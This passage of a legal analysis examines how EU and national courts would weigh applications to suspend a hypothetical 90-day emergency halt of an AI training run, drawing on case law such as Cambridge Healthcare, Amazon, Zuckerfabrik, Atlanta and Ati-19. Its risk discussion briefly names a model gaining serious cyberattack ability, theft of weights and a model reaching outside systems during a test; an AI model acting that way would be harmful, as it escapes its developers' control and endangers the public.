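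The Commission's own approval of flusilazole weakened its health objection. Under the pesticides directive, it could approve only substances that it expected not to harm human health when used properly, and it was allowing farmers to spray flusilazole on major crops. To tip the balance in its favour, the Commission needed evidence that a longer approval or a wider choice of crops would create an additional danger serious enough to justify acting before judgment. Without that evidence, Du Pont's probable loss of customers weighed more. Du Pont eventually lost the case, but the suspension was still valuable to it because the General Court did not dismiss its main action until 2013.

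The Commission would face a similar problem if it halted one developer's training run while leaving an equally capable model on sale. It would also have difficulty if it had known about the test results for two months and let training continue, because a judge may reasonably ask why a danger it had tolerated now requires an immediate halt.

However, an authority can answer that question, and a developer that wins a suspension because the judge overlooked the answer may later lose it. This happened to Cambridge Healthcare Supplies, a small British company that earned 35% to 40% of its turnover from a slimming drug containing phentermine. In 1996 the Commission had let such drugs stay on sale with changes to the information for doctors and patients. In March 2000 it ordered member states to withdraw them.

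The President of the Court of First Instance suspended the withdrawal for the company in October 2000. He agreed that health takes precedence over money, but wrote that a judge must still examine the facts. The headnote of his order in a parallel case, *Trenker*, available on BAILII, states the same rule. In the company's case, he thought the Commission had used identical data in 1996 and 2000 and had not shown that the earlier precautions were insufficient.

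The Commission appealed, and the President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside in *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001). The Commission's expert committee had explained why its conclusion had changed. Newer medical guidelines required a treatment for obesity to produce significant weight loss lasting at least a year, and phentermine did not meet that standard. Doctors can accept some side effects only if the drug works. The first judge had ignored this reasoning, which was in an annex to the decision, and so had distorted the decision's content.

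The Court's President then weighed the interests himself. The committee had reported psychotic reactions, a risk of dependence and possible damage to heart valves. Without a manifest error or a misuse of powers, he could not replace the committee's assessment with his own, so he gave priority to health. A developer would therefore have to answer every technical reason for the halt, including those in the annexes. A judge who suspended the halt without addressing all of them would give the Commission a good ground of appeal.

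The company had also argued that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal, and the Court's President found this unconvincing at first sight. The EU courts later annulled the withdrawal of a group of appetite suppressants, including the company's drug, because the Commission had lacked that power. Although its argument was correct, the company went without a suspension for the 19 months between the President's order and the first judgment in its favour. A developer that challenged a safety measure on the same ground would run the same risk.

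### The reversal in Amazon's case

Amazon lost its suspension even though its case involved no threat to life or health. In April 2023 the Commission designated its online store as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act, because it had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The designation brought two duties that Amazon wanted suspended. It had to let customers switch off recommendations based on their personal profile, and it had to compile a public, searchable register of the advertisements on its site, showing who had paid for each one, how long it ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached.

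The President of the General Court refused to suspend the duty on recommendations because Amazon had not proved irreparable harm, but he suspended publication of the register. He reasoned that if Amazon had to publish at once, competitors would learn its secrets and a later annulment would be "illusory". He added that a suspension would merely preserve the existing situation for a limited time. He weighed the interests in only a few paragraphs and did not discuss what the public would lose by waiting for the register.

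The Vice-President of the Court of Justice set this order aside because the Commission had not been heard on one point. He then decided the application himself instead of sending the case back. He agreed that Amazon had a prima facie case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm. He still refused the suspension, because the third test would add nothing to the second if irreparable harm alone decided the balance.

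On the first of the two questions, he found that annulment would still be useful to Amazon. The register needed constant updating, so a judgment in Amazon's favour would protect its future advertising campaigns even if it could not make the old information secret again. He distinguished this from cases about publishing a single report, where annulment after disclosure achieves nothing. He also found that publication would not endanger Amazon's existence or long-term development. Advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and the company had not proved a lasting loss of market share.

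On the other side, the Vice-President stressed that the Act was central to the EU's digital policy and aimed to protect fundamental rights. A suspension could delay those aims for several years and allow a harmful online environment to persist, which was enough even though the Commission had not shown that the aims would be permanently defeated. Amazon said that the Act's general rules gave sufficient protection in the meantime, but he refused to second-guess the legislature's view that very large platforms need stricter ones. A suspension would also change the existing situation, because Amazon would escape duties that other very large platforms had to obey.

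Within six days of the ruling, the President of the General Court asked the parties to another application under the same Act how the ruling affected their case.

A developer could distinguish its case from Amazon's. Annulment would help it much less than it would help Amazon, because a 90-day halt imposes no continuing duty that a later judgment could end. The point about competitors would also favour the developer, since the halt singles out one company and a suspension would put it back under the same rules as everyone else. Finally, no legislature has decided that this training run should stop.

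These are good arguments, but the main difficulty remains that a credible risk of serious cyberattacks could outweigh the loss of 90 days, given that a few years' delay to an advertising register could outweigh irreparable harm to Amazon. Only a developer facing insolvency could claim that its existence was at stake. Cambridge Healthcare Supplies made that claim, but the Court found that the company had not proved it and added that health would have prevailed even if it had.

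### The Commission's argument from irreversible danger

In the hypothetical case, the Commission would probably put its argument as follows:

1. With further training, the model could carry out serious cyberattacks with little human help.
2. This could cause harm before judgment, even if the developer does not release the model.
3. Nobody could undo that harm afterwards.
4. The developer would lose mainly money and time, and only for 90 days.

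The judge should therefore keep the halt in force, because suspending it by mistake might do many people much more harm than the loss of some money that one company would suffer if the judge wrongly refused. A national authority defending its own halt would make much the same argument.

The developer would argue that the danger is speculative because nobody has suffered an attack, and that a test on an early version may reveal little about whether the finished model could carry out such attacks, or whether they would succeed against a real network with people defending it. This argument would probably fail unless the tests were unsound, because the judge in *Pfizer* required so little certainty.

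The source of the evidence would also matter. The judge in *Cambridge Healthcare Supplies* deferred to the expert committee partly because the company had argued its case before it. The AI Act has a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to dangerous models. If the panel had examined the tests and heard the developer, a judge would be very reluctant to disagree with it. An order the Commission issued on day 0 without a hearing deserves less deference, at least until the Commission has heard the developer and reviewed the order.

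The Commission's case for the stop on training is weakest on whether harm could occur before release, because the public cannot use the model while the ban on supply stays in force. The Commission would need to show another route to harm, such as theft of the weights, misuse by staff, or the model reaching outside systems during a test. A developer with poor security would have no good answer to the risk of theft. A developer that could produce a recent security audit, and that trained on machines without internet access, could argue that the ban on supply already deals with most of the danger.

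The Commission could correctly respond that training increases the danger even if security stays the same, because a more capable model is more attractive to thieves and does more damage if stolen. But the judge would still need evidence that theft was a real possibility at this company. With only general warnings about hackers, the Commission would be in much the same position as in *Du Pont*, where it could name a concern but not show why that concern required the restrictions before judgment.

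The Commission has a strong argument that the harm from a leak would be irreversible, because a company cannot recall copies of its model's weights from strangers. In the vaccine contracts case, the balance favoured the Commission because disclosing the negotiators' details would have made its appeal largely pointless, according to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In a dispute over a halt, the Commission could use the same reasoning to keep the model from spreading.

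For a large technology group, the loss would mostly be one of money and time, and a judge who accepted its evidence of lost market share could still treat the harm as commercial. A start-up that has proved it will become insolvent would lose more, because the halt would end the company and harm its employees and creditors. A judge could not dismiss that as a pause, though the beef order shows that even the threatened loss of tens of thousands of jobs may not outweigh the danger.

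### Rivals abroad and the cost of delay

The developer would also argue that a halt achieves little, because companies in other countries will build the same capability anyway. EU judges have not required a protective measure to remove a danger everywhere. Pfizer could continue to sell its antibiotic outside the EU, and resistant bacteria can cross borders, but the President still gave priority to health within the EU. The beef ban applied only to the United Kingdom, although other member states had some cases of BSE. The judges accepted this because the United Kingdom had reported 97.9% of the cases in Europe.

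The developer could use that figure to improve its argument. Britain was the main source of the danger, whereas one training run may be a small part of the danger from capable AI models. If several companies abroad already sold models with the same ability, and the developer could show this, it could argue that the halt would protect the public much less than the Commission claimed. Predicting that a competitor would catch up within the year would be a weaker argument. The Commission could reply that it also has powers over foreign models on the EU market, and that a few months without a new source of attacks are worth having.

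Delay may also harm the public. A hospital might want the new model for its research, and security teams might want it to find flaws before criminals do. In *Cambridge Healthcare Supplies*, the company argued that withdrawal would deprive patients of a useful drug and close at least 85% of the private clinics that prescribed it. The argument did not change the result, partly because patients could use other treatments. The hypothetical halt leaves the developer's older models on sale, and customers can buy from competitors, so the Commission would argue that they too have alternatives.

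The point about security teams is harder to answer, because their interest concerns the same danger that the halt addresses. If the model can find serious flaws in software, its developer could use it to help repair them. This supports giving selected defenders supervised access to the saved version, but it is a reason to continue training only if they need abilities that version lacks.

### What fast progress changes

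Both sides would rely on the speed of AI progress. The developer would cite it to show urgency, but the Commission would argue that a model that is barely dangerous on day 0 may be much more dangerous by day 60, and that hospitals and power companies cannot repair their systems that quickly. The Commission could add that old test results may understate what the model can now do.

A halt also achieves less if other developers will soon reach the same capability, because it then only postpones the danger. The delay is valuable if people use it, for instance to repair the flaws that the model exploited or to improve the developer's security. The Commission should therefore tell the judge what will happen during the 90 days and when it will test the model again. Without such a plan, it would be asking the developer to give up its place in the market for a delay that nobody was using. In *Pfizer*,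 the President mentioned the Council's date for re-examining its ban when he rejected the claim of irreparable harm.

If the tests are sound and the Commission has a plan, fast progress probably helps the Commission's case more than the developer's. The developer's loss grows each week, but much of it remains commercial. The possible harm from the model also grows, and it could affect people who never agreed to the risk. A judge unsure about both forecasts would most likely keep the halt in force.

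The ban on supply would almost certainly survive the balance of interests in these circumstances. The stop on training would probably survive too, but the Commission's case for it is weaker because its power to order the stop is doubtful and the ban on supply already provides some protection. The developer's best chance is to ask the judge to suspend only part of the order.

### Suspending part of the halt

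Partial relief is an ordinary outcome. In the first Amazon order, the President suspended the duty to publish the register but still required Amazon to compile it. This kept Amazon's information secret while ensuring that the register would be ready if Amazon lost. In Facebook's dispute over internal documents, the President ordered a procedure for a few Commission officials to inspect the most sensitive ones in a secure virtual data room, with Facebook's lawyers present, instead of exempting those documents altogether.

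A developer could ask for several kinds of partial relief. The hypothetical order already lets the developer keep its weights and sell its older models, but an authority acting quickly might write a broader order that bans any use of the model or shuts down related services.

| What the developer asks to do | What it would gain | Danger that would remain | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, back up and check the saved weights | It could resume the run without repeating work | Theft of the weights | Yes, with security conditions |
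| Continue existing services | Revenue, and stable service for customers | Little, unless the older models are also dangerous | Yes |
| Run safety tests on the saved weights | Evidence for lifting the halt early | Misuse or an accident during testing | Probably yes, on isolated machines |
| Train only to remove the dangerous ability | A safer model before day 90 | The training might also improve other abilities | Uncertain |
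| Resume the full run on isolated machines | Most of the remaining days | A more capable model that someone could steal | Probably no |

Permission to run safety tests could help the developer even though it would not by itself recover any training days, because good results might persuade the Commission to end the halt or the judge to vary an earlier refusal of interim relief. Refusing permission would be hard to justify, since the Commission also needs the tests to find out whether its fears are correct.

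A request for permission to do training that would remove the dangerous ability is the hardest to judge. The developer would say that, without this exception, the halt forbids the work that could make the model safe. The Commission would worry that nobody could tell this work apart from ordinary training. The developer could offer to fix the amount of computing power in advance, to let officials inspect the training data, and to stop if tests showed the model had become better at attacks.

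Such safeguards have to be verifiable. Britain also made narrower requests in the beef case, such as to export meat from herds that had never had BSE and from cattle born after 1 May 1996. The judges refused because the country lacked a reliable system for marking animals and tracing their movements, so officials could not check where each animal had lived. Some 11,000 infected animals had come from herds that nobody could identify. A developer's promise to train safely would be similarly hard to verify if it kept poor records of its training runs.

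The Commission relaxed the beef ban during the proceedings. On 11 June 1996 it lifted the ban on bovine semen, which scientists considered safe. It also agreed to allow gelatin and tallow if producers followed approved methods under official supervision, with exports to resume only after EU inspections. Britain then withdrew its requests for those products. The lawsuit probably did not cause the change, because the Commission had proposed it the day before Britain sued. But the example shows that the Commission was persuaded by a defined process that inspectors could check. A developer could offer the AI Office similar terms at the hearing after the order, while its application is pending.

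The developer must include each fallback in its original application. When Amazon faced losing its suspension on appeal, it asked for 28 days to prepare the register, citing technical reasons. The Vice-President rejected the request as inadmissible without considering those reasons, because Amazon had not asked the General Court for such a period. A developer that asked only for the whole halt to end could likewise be too late to ask on appeal for permission to run its tests.

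## When a national authority enforces an EU halt: the Zuckerfabrik and Atlanta conditions

In the second version of the 90-day order, the Council has adopted a regulation under Article 122 TFEU that requires member states to halt training runs of this kind, and a national authority has served the order on the developer. The developer believes the regulation is invalid, but under *Foto-Frost* a national judge cannot declare it so. The judge may still suspend the national order until the Court of Justice has ruled on the regulation. The conditions for doing so come from *Zuckerfabrik* and *Atlanta*, two disputes between German companies and German authorities over sugar and bananas respectively.

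### A levy on sugar

In *Council Regulation (EEC) No 1914/87* (1987), the Council of the European Communities imposed a special levy on sugar producers for a marketing year that had ended two days earlier. It wanted to recover what the Community had lost that year by subsidising exports of surplus sugar. In October 1987, German customs offices demanded about DM 1.98 million from one producer, Zuckerfabrik Süderdithmarschen, and DM 1.68 million from another, Zuckerfabrik Soest. Both argued that the regulation was invalid, and finance courts in Hamburg and Düsseldorf suspended the demands. The Hamburg court also asked the Court of Justice whether it could do this, since a regulation applies directly in every member state and a suspension keeps it from taking full effect.

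In *Zuckerfabrik Süderdithmarschen AG v Hauptzollamt Itzehoe* (1991), the Court of Justice held that a national court can suspend a national measure based on an EU regulation while the regulation's validity is in dispute. The Court reasoned that companies affected by such a measure have a right to challenge the regulation in a national court, and that this right would be worth little if they always had to obey until the Court of Justice ruled. A company that sues in Luxembourg can also ask for suspension under what is now Article 278 TFEU. Because a national court's reference on validity is another way of reviewing the same kind of act, a company that has to use that route should have the same interim protection.

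The Court also relied on *Factortame* (1990), where it had held that national courts must be able to suspend a national law that may conflict with EU law. It reasoned that interim protection should not depend on whether the challenged rule is national or European.

However, the Court required national judges to use the same conditions that it applies itself. If each member state used its own test, a regulation might apply in one country and not in the next. The Court left only procedural matters to national law, such as how to file and examine the application.

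The sugar producers lost because the Court upheld the levy in the same judgment, three years after the Düsseldorf court had suspended the demand on Zuckerfabrik Soest.

### Bananas and positive orders

In July 1993 a Council regulation replaced the member states' separate rules on banana imports with a common quota and ended Germany's duty-free quota. Importers of bananas from most of Latin America now paid ECU 100 per tonne within the quota and ECU 850 outside it. The 18 companies of the Atlanta group thought their share of the quota was too small. Suspending the decision on their share would not have given them a larger one, so they asked the administrative court in Frankfurt to order additional import licences. On 1 December 1993 the court ordered them for November and December and referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

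Spain and Italy argued that a positive order of this kind disturbs EU law more than a suspension does. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Atlanta Fruchthandelsgesellschaft mbH and others v Bundesamt für Ernährung und Forstwirtschaft* (1995). The Court can itself order any necessary interim measure under what is now Article 279, so national courts need a matching power. National courts can consider the effects of a particular measure when they weigh the interests.

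As in the EU courts in Luxembourg, a developer would need a positive order only if the Council's regulation required a permit for large training runs, or if the developer asked for permission to continue on isolated machines.

### Serious doubts about the regulation

The national judge must have serious doubts about whether the regulation is valid. According to the Court of Justice, the judge must not only refer the question but explain in the interim order why the Court should find the regulation invalid. The judge must also take into account how much discretion the EU institutions have in the field.

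This condition formally matches the prima facie case required in Luxembourg, but it looks harder to meet in practice. The President of the General Court can leave a difficult question to the judges in the main action, whereas a national judge has to take a position against an EU act and justify that position in writing. The instruction about discretion also seems hard to reconcile with *IMS Health*, where the President refused to apply the limited review of the main action unchanged at the interim stage.

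National judges sometimes find such doubts, and they are sometimes right. Mondaq's *EU Requirement to List Ingredients of Animal Feed Stuffs* reports that in 2003 the High Court in London applied the conditions and suspended British rules that implemented an EU directive on animal feed labels. In *ABNA Ltd* (2005), the Court of Justice found it disproportionate to make manufacturers reveal the exact percentage of each ingredient to any customer who asked.

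The developer's best argument would be that Article 122 does not allow the Council to halt AI training. The Court decides for itself whether a treaty article covers a measure, based on the measure's aim and content, so the Council's discretion matters less here. Doubts about the regulation's validity would be strongest if its preamble referred only to cyberattacks in general and documented no economic threat. A judgment in Parliament's lawsuit over the defence loan scheme would be the best available guide.

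An argument that the halt is disproportionate would be much less useful, because the Council has wide discretion in complex assessments. A national judge would struggle to explain why the Court should override the Council on disputed test results.

### The duty to refer

A judge who suspends the order must also refer the regulation's validity to the Court of Justice, unless the question is already before it. The Krüger case clarified this duty. Krüger, a German manufacturer, had received an export refund of DM 89,411 for the milk powder in its instant cappuccino. The customs office demanded the money back because the EU rules granted refunds for preparations based on coffee, whereas Krüger's product was based on coffee extract. The finance court in Hamburg suspected that the rules discriminated between similar products, so it suspended the demand and referred the question of their validity.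 It also gave leave to appeal against the suspension, but doubted whether EU law allowed this.

The Court of Justice's *Krüger GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (1997) confirmed that a national court that orders a suspension must make a reference to the Court of Justice, and that the suspension can be appealed. If a higher court sets the suspension aside, the EU rules apply again in full and the reference has no further purpose. According to the *Opinion of Advocate General Elmer* (1997), the independent advice the judges received before ruling, the reference is needed because a court that suspends a national order in these circumstances provisionally encroaches on an EU measure, and only the Court of Justice can settle whether it was right to do so.

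Under these judgments, a lower court therefore has to refer the question of the regulation's validity only if it suspends the halt. If it refuses to suspend, the developer could get neither interim relief nor a ruling on the regulation. Courts of last instance have a separate duty to refer doubts about validity. The commentary *The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)* discusses a March 2026 judgment on their obligation to give reasons when they refuse to refer.

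The main action in Luxembourg plays the same role as the reference, but the developer chooses its own pleas there, whereas a national judge writes the questions referred. A careful developer would offer the judge a draft, because a question limited to proportionality might leave the stronger argument about Article 122 unexamined. Writing the reference need not delay relief. The Frankfurt court granted the licences and made the reference on the same day.

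A developer could also argue, drawing on *Krüger*, that the regulation, properly read, does not cover its run, for instance because the threshold counts only computing power already used. In that case, the Court of Justice read the refund rules as covering both kinds of cappuccino powder, which removed the reason for the customs office's demand. It never decided whether the rules were valid. If the judge accepted the developer's reading, the mistake would be the national authority's own, and the developer would not have to cast doubt on the validity of an EU act.

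### Urgency in a national court

The harm must be serious and irreparable, as in Luxembourg, and must occur before the Court of Justice can rule on the regulation. The start-up that will run out of money could therefore meet this condition, but the rich developer very probably could not.

However, national courts may be more receptive to an individual company's hardship. T. Port, a German banana importer, had a very small quota under the 1993 regulation because a Colombian supplier had broken its contract during the years used to calculate quotas. The company was also committed to long-term purchases in Ecuador and said it faced bankruptcy. German courts twice refused it extra licences. In January 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court quashed the second refusal because the lower court should have considered whether bankruptcy would irreparably infringe the company's right to property. Two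 weeks later the higher administrative court in Hesse ordered licences for 2,500 tonnes.

The case is also good evidence that the national route can be fast. Port's second application failed at first instance on 8 December 1994 and on appeal on 23 December. The Constitutional Court ruled on 25 January, and the company's licences were ordered on 9 February. Three courts therefore made four decisions in 63 days, whereas the President in Luxembourg took 81 days to make one in *ByteDance*. National judges also need no translation of the file and can often call a hearing at short notice, though speed depends on the country and the court.

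A national judge must also accept any findings the Court of Justice has already made about the harm that an EU act causes, unless the company can show that its situation differs from that of others in its sector. A start-up with a signed investment agreement that expires during the halt could show this, but a large developer that pleaded only lost time could not, because every halted company loses time.

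### The EU interest

The judge must take due account of the EU's interest in having its rules applied. This condition corresponds to the balance of interests in Luxembourg, but the Court of Justice broke it into more specific steps. The national judge has to ask:

- whether the EU act would lose all its effect if authorities did not apply it immediately;
- what would happen if many other courts granted relief for similar reasons;
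- what distinguishes the applicant from other companies in the sector;
- whether relief would expose the EU to a financial risk, in which case the judge must be able to require a deposit or other security.

The sugar producers could satisfy the first of these easily. A levy that customs collects three years late keeps most of its value, and security can protect the rest. A 90-day halt serves no purpose once the 90 days have passed, so suspending it until the Court of Justice ruled would deprive the regulation of all effect on this developer. This is probably the hardest condition for a developer to meet when the halt is short.

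The developer would answer that the regulation protects the EU as a whole, and that allowing one run on well-guarded machines would leave most of that protection in place. The judge would then have to consider what would happen if other courts also granted relief. The Article 122 argument applies equally to every developer, so if it justifies suspending one national order, it justifies suspending them all, and the regulation would lose its effect within weeks. The more convincing that argument is, the more the developer needs something particular to itself, such as imminent insolvency or a recent security audit that its competitors could not match.

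The national judge must also consider public safety. The EU courts gave it great weight in the health cases, and a national judge who must apply the same conditions could hardly give it less. The judge might well refuse interim relief even after finding serious doubts about the regulation's validity and that the start-up would certainly be ruined.

The Frankfurt court's condition in the banana case shows that security need not be money. The importers received extra licences for 1993 only if they left the same quantity of their 1994 licences unused for the time being. If they lost, the authority could deduct the extra quantity from their 1994 licences. A judge could similarly let the developer train on condition that it kept the weights produced during the suspension separate, did not supply them to anyone, and deleted them if the Court upheld the regulation. This would reassure the judge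 that the weights would not be supplied to others, but it would not protect them from theft before the Court ruled.

The EU may have no representative in a national court to explain its interest. The national authority defends the order there, whereas in Luxembourg the defendant is the institution that adopted the act. That authority may have little enthusiasm for the regulation behind the order. Germany, for instance, had sued to annul the banana regulation that its federal food office had to apply. In *Krüger*, the Commission asked the Court of Justice to require judges inclined to grant relief to hear the institution concerned first. The Court left this to each national court's rules of procedure. Elmer thought judges would usually get the information they needed from the parties, although he urged them to use their wide powers "with care and restraint".

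A weak defence of the halt would help the developer at first, but it could make the suspension easier to overturn on appeal. The judge would do better to give the Council and the Commission a few days to comment, and the developer should not oppose this.

### Respect for earlier EU rulings

A national judge must follow the EU courts' existing decisions on the act. If the Court of Justice has upheld the regulation, or the General Court has done so in a final judgment, the judge may not grant interim relief and must revoke any already granted, unless the developer relies on different grounds. The judge must also respect EU rulings on applications for similar interim relief, especially the EU courts' assessment of the EU interest. Article 278 contains no such condition, although the President of the General Court would still follow the Court of Justice.

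In June 1993 the Court of Justice refused Germany interim relief against the banana regulation. Five months later the Frankfurt court gave the Atlanta companies extra import licences anyway. Under the rules the Court of Justice announced in 1995, the Frankfurt judges would have had to explain how these importers' situation differed from that of the sector whose losses Germany had already pleaded. By then the Court had also dismissed Germany's main action against the regulation.

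A friendly government could therefore hurt the developer's chances of interim relief. If a member state challenged the Council's regulation in the Court of Justice and asked for suspension, the Vice-President might refuse because the danger of cyberattacks outweighed AI companies' losses. National judges throughout the EU would have to accept that assessment. The developer would have a better chance if its own application came first, or if the government sought only annulment and left the companies to apply for interim relief.

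### Where national courts have no power

A company can use these conditions only against a national measure that rests on an EU act, not against an EU institution's failure to act. T. Port's case ultimately failed for this reason. The regulation allowed the Commission to adopt special rules for importers in hardship, but the Commission had not done so. The Court of Justice's *T. Port GmbH & Co. KG v Bundesanstalt für Landwirtschaft und Ernährung* (1996) held that national judges cannot order interim measures in such a case, because they cannot ask the Court of Justice to rule that an institution has failed to act. The company had to ask the Commission for the rules it needed and, if nothing happened, sue in Luxembourg, where interim measures are available.

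The same problem would arise if the Council's regulation let the Commission exempt safe training runs and the Commission did not answer the developer's request for an exemption. A national judge could suspend the halt on the ground that the regulation was invalid, but could not grant a provisional exemption. To sue over the Commission's silence, the developer would first have to call on it to act and then wait two months, and by then most of the 90 days would have passed. An express refusal would be better for the developer, which could challenge it at once.

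National authorities cannot suspend an EU measure as national courts can. In *ABNA*, British, Italian and Dutch courts had all referred the same feed directive to the Court of Justice. The question arose whether an authority in one country could stop applying the directive once a court in another had suspended it. The Court held that it could not, because only courts can check whether the conditions are met in a particular case, and authorities lack the independence this requires. An authority that thought the Council's regulation unlawful would therefore still have to serve and enforce the halt order.

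### How long the suspension lasts

The suspension can continue until the Court of Justice rules. If the Court upholds the regulation, the national judge must end the suspension. If the Court declares the regulation invalid, the national order and similar orders elsewhere lose their basis.

Court of Justice proceedings that ended in 2025 took 16.7 months on average, and preliminary rulings took 16.9, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). The cases that shaped this area of law took longer.

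| Case | Reference reached the Court | Judgment | Approximate wait | Result for the EU act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zuckerfabrik* | May 1988 | February 1991 | 33 months | Upheld |
| *Atlanta* | December 1993 | November 1995 | 23 months | Already upheld in 1994 |
| *T. Port* | March 1995 | November 1996 | 20 months | No ruling on validity |
| *Krüger* | October 1995 | July 1997 | 21 months | No ruling on validity |
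| *ABNA* | October 2003 | December 2005 | 25 months | Partly invalid |

An average reference to the Court of Justice would take about 510 days, so a suspension would outlast the 90-day halt by more than a year. In practice, it would cover all the remaining days of the halt unless a higher national court set it aside or an EU ruling forced the judge to revoke it. The Court of Justice's answer would come too late to affect this run, but it would still matter for a damages claim, a fine for disobedience, or a second halt under the same regulation.

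The Court of Justice of the European Union has two faster procedures. EIPA, an institute that trains public officials, says in its course material that the urgent procedure applies only to the area of freedom, security and justice, which includes criminal and family law. A case about a halt based on Article 122 would not qualify. The expedited procedure, which has existed since 2000 according to the Court, has no such limit. The referring court can request it, or the President of the Court can start it without a request. The developer can only try to persuade the national judge to request it.

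Such requests seldom succeed. In *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, Gaudissart counts 88 cases in 2025 with a request or proposal for one of the two procedures. The Court used the urgent procedure in four cases and granted two requests for the expedited procedure, which the President also applied in a third case on his own initiative. That third case, about temporary protection for displaced people, began and ended in 2025. A reference about an emergency halt of AI training would have a better claim to priority than most, but even an unusually quick judgment, after five or six months, would come after the 90 days had ended.

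The authority would have more reason than the developer to want an expedited reference, because a suspended halt protects nobody while the Court deliberates. A judge inclined to suspend the order but worried about the danger could ask the Court to expedite the case, to limit the harm if the regulation turns out to be valid.

### When two national courts disagree

National courts applying the same conditions can still reach different results. Suppose a German court suspends the halt for a start-up on day 25, and a week later a French court refuses to suspend an identical order against a competitor. Both decisions may be correct if only the start-up faced bankruptcy, but the courts may also disagree about Article 122.

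The German suspension would not help the French company. It affects only the order before the German court, and under *ABNA* the French authority may not, out of fairness, stop enforcing its own order. The French company could appeal, or apply again if national procedure allows it, and cite the German judge's published reasons to support serious doubts about the regulation's validity. The French judge would not need to make a second reference, because the question of validity would already be before the Court of Justice.

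But each suspension makes the next one harder to justify under the EU interest condition. The first judge can treat many similar orders as only a possibility, while later judges can see how many have already been granted. An early applicant has to persuade a judge to make a reference, but faces the weakest objection about cumulative effect.

A developer with data centres in France and Germany might move its run to Germany after a court there suspends the halt. The French order would probably still bind the French company that controls the run, and the German authority could serve a new order on the German site. The risk of such moves would also strengthen the case against suspension, since a halt protects very little if companies can escape it by copying a file across a border. A judge could address this by limiting the suspension to a named run at a named site.

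National courts may also differ in how readily they refer questions to the Court of Justice. From 2021 to 2025, German courts made 425 references and Italian courts 360, compared with 107 from France and 52 from Ireland, according to the Court of Justice. These figures suggest that some judges would find the reference that accompanies a suspension more routine than others would. They partly reflect population and the kinds of dispute that arise, so they do not prove that a German judge would suspend a halt more easily.

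The two companies would remain under different rules until the Court of Justice ruled. Its Vice-President could reduce the difference sooner if a member state challenged the regulation and applied for its suspension. Granting the application would lift the halt for all developers, while refusing it would require the German court to reconsider whether the start-up before it was really a special case.

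## When a member state orders the halt under its own law

In the third version of the 90-day order, a government or police authority acts under national public safety or security law. The order is not based on an EU act, so the *Zuckerfabrik* and *Atlanta* conditions do not apply. The judge applies the national test for interim relief and can suspend the halt without a reference to the Court of Justice. EU law sets a minimum standard only where the order falls within the scope of EU law.

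### The duty to make interim relief available

The minimum standard comes from a dispute over fishing. In the 1980s a group of companies with mostly Spanish owners and directors ran 95 fishing vessels on the British register, which let them fish against British quotas. Parliament responded with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which admitted a vessel to a new register only if its owners were essentially British. The companies would lose the right to fish on 1 April 1989. They argued that the Act breached Community law, and in March 1989 a London court suspended it for them. The Court of Appeal reversed this 12 days later, holding that English judges had no power to suspend an Act of Parliament. The House of Lords accepted that the companies would suffer irreparable damage, but agreed that English law did not allow it to suspend the Act.

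In *The Queen v Secretary of State for Transport, ex parte Factortame* (1990), the Court of Justice held that a national court must set aside a rule of national law if that rule is the only obstacle to interim relief in a dispute governed by Community law. Otherwise the final judgment might come too late to have full effect. A member state therefore could not protect a halt with a law forbidding judges to suspend it.

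*Factortame* left open when a judge should grant interim relief. In *Unibet* (2007), which concerned a betting company that wanted to advertise in Sweden despite a prohibition in the country's lottery law, the Court of Justice held that national law sets the criteria. But those criteria may not be less favourable than the ones for similar claims under national law (the principle of equivalence), and they may not make interim protection of EU rights practically impossible or excessively difficult (the principle of effectiveness).

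The Court added that a company lacks effective protection if it can contest a rule only by breaking it and defending itself against the penalties. A member state could not, for example, require a developer to keep training in defiance of the halt and raise its objections only when prosecuted.

### Ati-19 and the sealed restaurant

Neither judgment settled how much a judge must examine before refusing relief. The Court of Justice addressed that question in July 2025, in a case that began with a tax inspection in Bulgaria. On 3 August 2023 inspectors posing as customers bought food and drink for about EUR 8 at a fast-food restaurant in Blagoevgrad, and an employee took their cash without giving them a receipt. The inspectors then found BGN 573.55 in the till, although the restaurant had recorded sales of only BGN 327.80 that day.

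The tax authority fined the operator, a one-person company called Ati-19, BGN 1,000 (about EUR 500). It also ordered the restaurant sealed for 14 days from 21 September, even if a legal challenge was still pending on that date.

Ati-19 had three days to contest the order for immediate enforcement. It received the papers on 6 September and sued on 14 September, so the administrative court in Blagoevgrad rejected that part of its action as late. The company then used another procedure to ask the court to suspend enforcement. As the court understood Bulgarian law, a judge deciding such a request could consider only whether enforcement would cause serious or hard-to-repair damage, and could not check the facts behind the sealing or whether it was likely to be unlawful. The court asked the Court of Justice whether this satisfied Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy.

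In *„Ati-19“ EOOD v Nachalnik na otdel „Operativni deynosti“* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Bulgaria was implementing EU law when it sealed premises to protect the collection of VAT, even though the VAT directive only permits such measures. Article 47 of the Charter therefore applied. The Court accepted that national authorities may sometimes have to enforce EU obligations immediately. But a judge deciding whether to suspend enforcement must weigh the public and private interests and also examine, "at least in summary form", whether the measure is lawful. Otherwise a court could leave even a manifestly unlawful measure in force because the damage was not serious enough.

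The Bulgarian government maintained that its law already allowed this examination. The Court left the judges in Blagoevgrad to decide whether it did. They had to interpret their procedural law in line with Article 47 if possible, even if this meant abandoning settled case law, and otherwise had to disapply the rules that prevented the examination.

### Would the ruling cover a halt order?

A government defending a halt would first point out that the Court's formal answer covers only coercive measures "of a criminal nature". The sealing was a response to a past infringement and came on top of a fine. In *Beach and bar management* (2025), decided on the same day, the Court considered whether imposing both a fine and a sealing punishes a company twice for one offence. A halt order aims to prevent future cyberattacks, so a judge would probably not class it as criminal.

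This objection is fairly weak. The Court relied on the general duty to make interim relief effective and cited a case about loan repayments to a bank, so its reasons do not depend on the criminal nature of the sealing. The words "of a criminal nature" probably appear in the answer because they were in the question.

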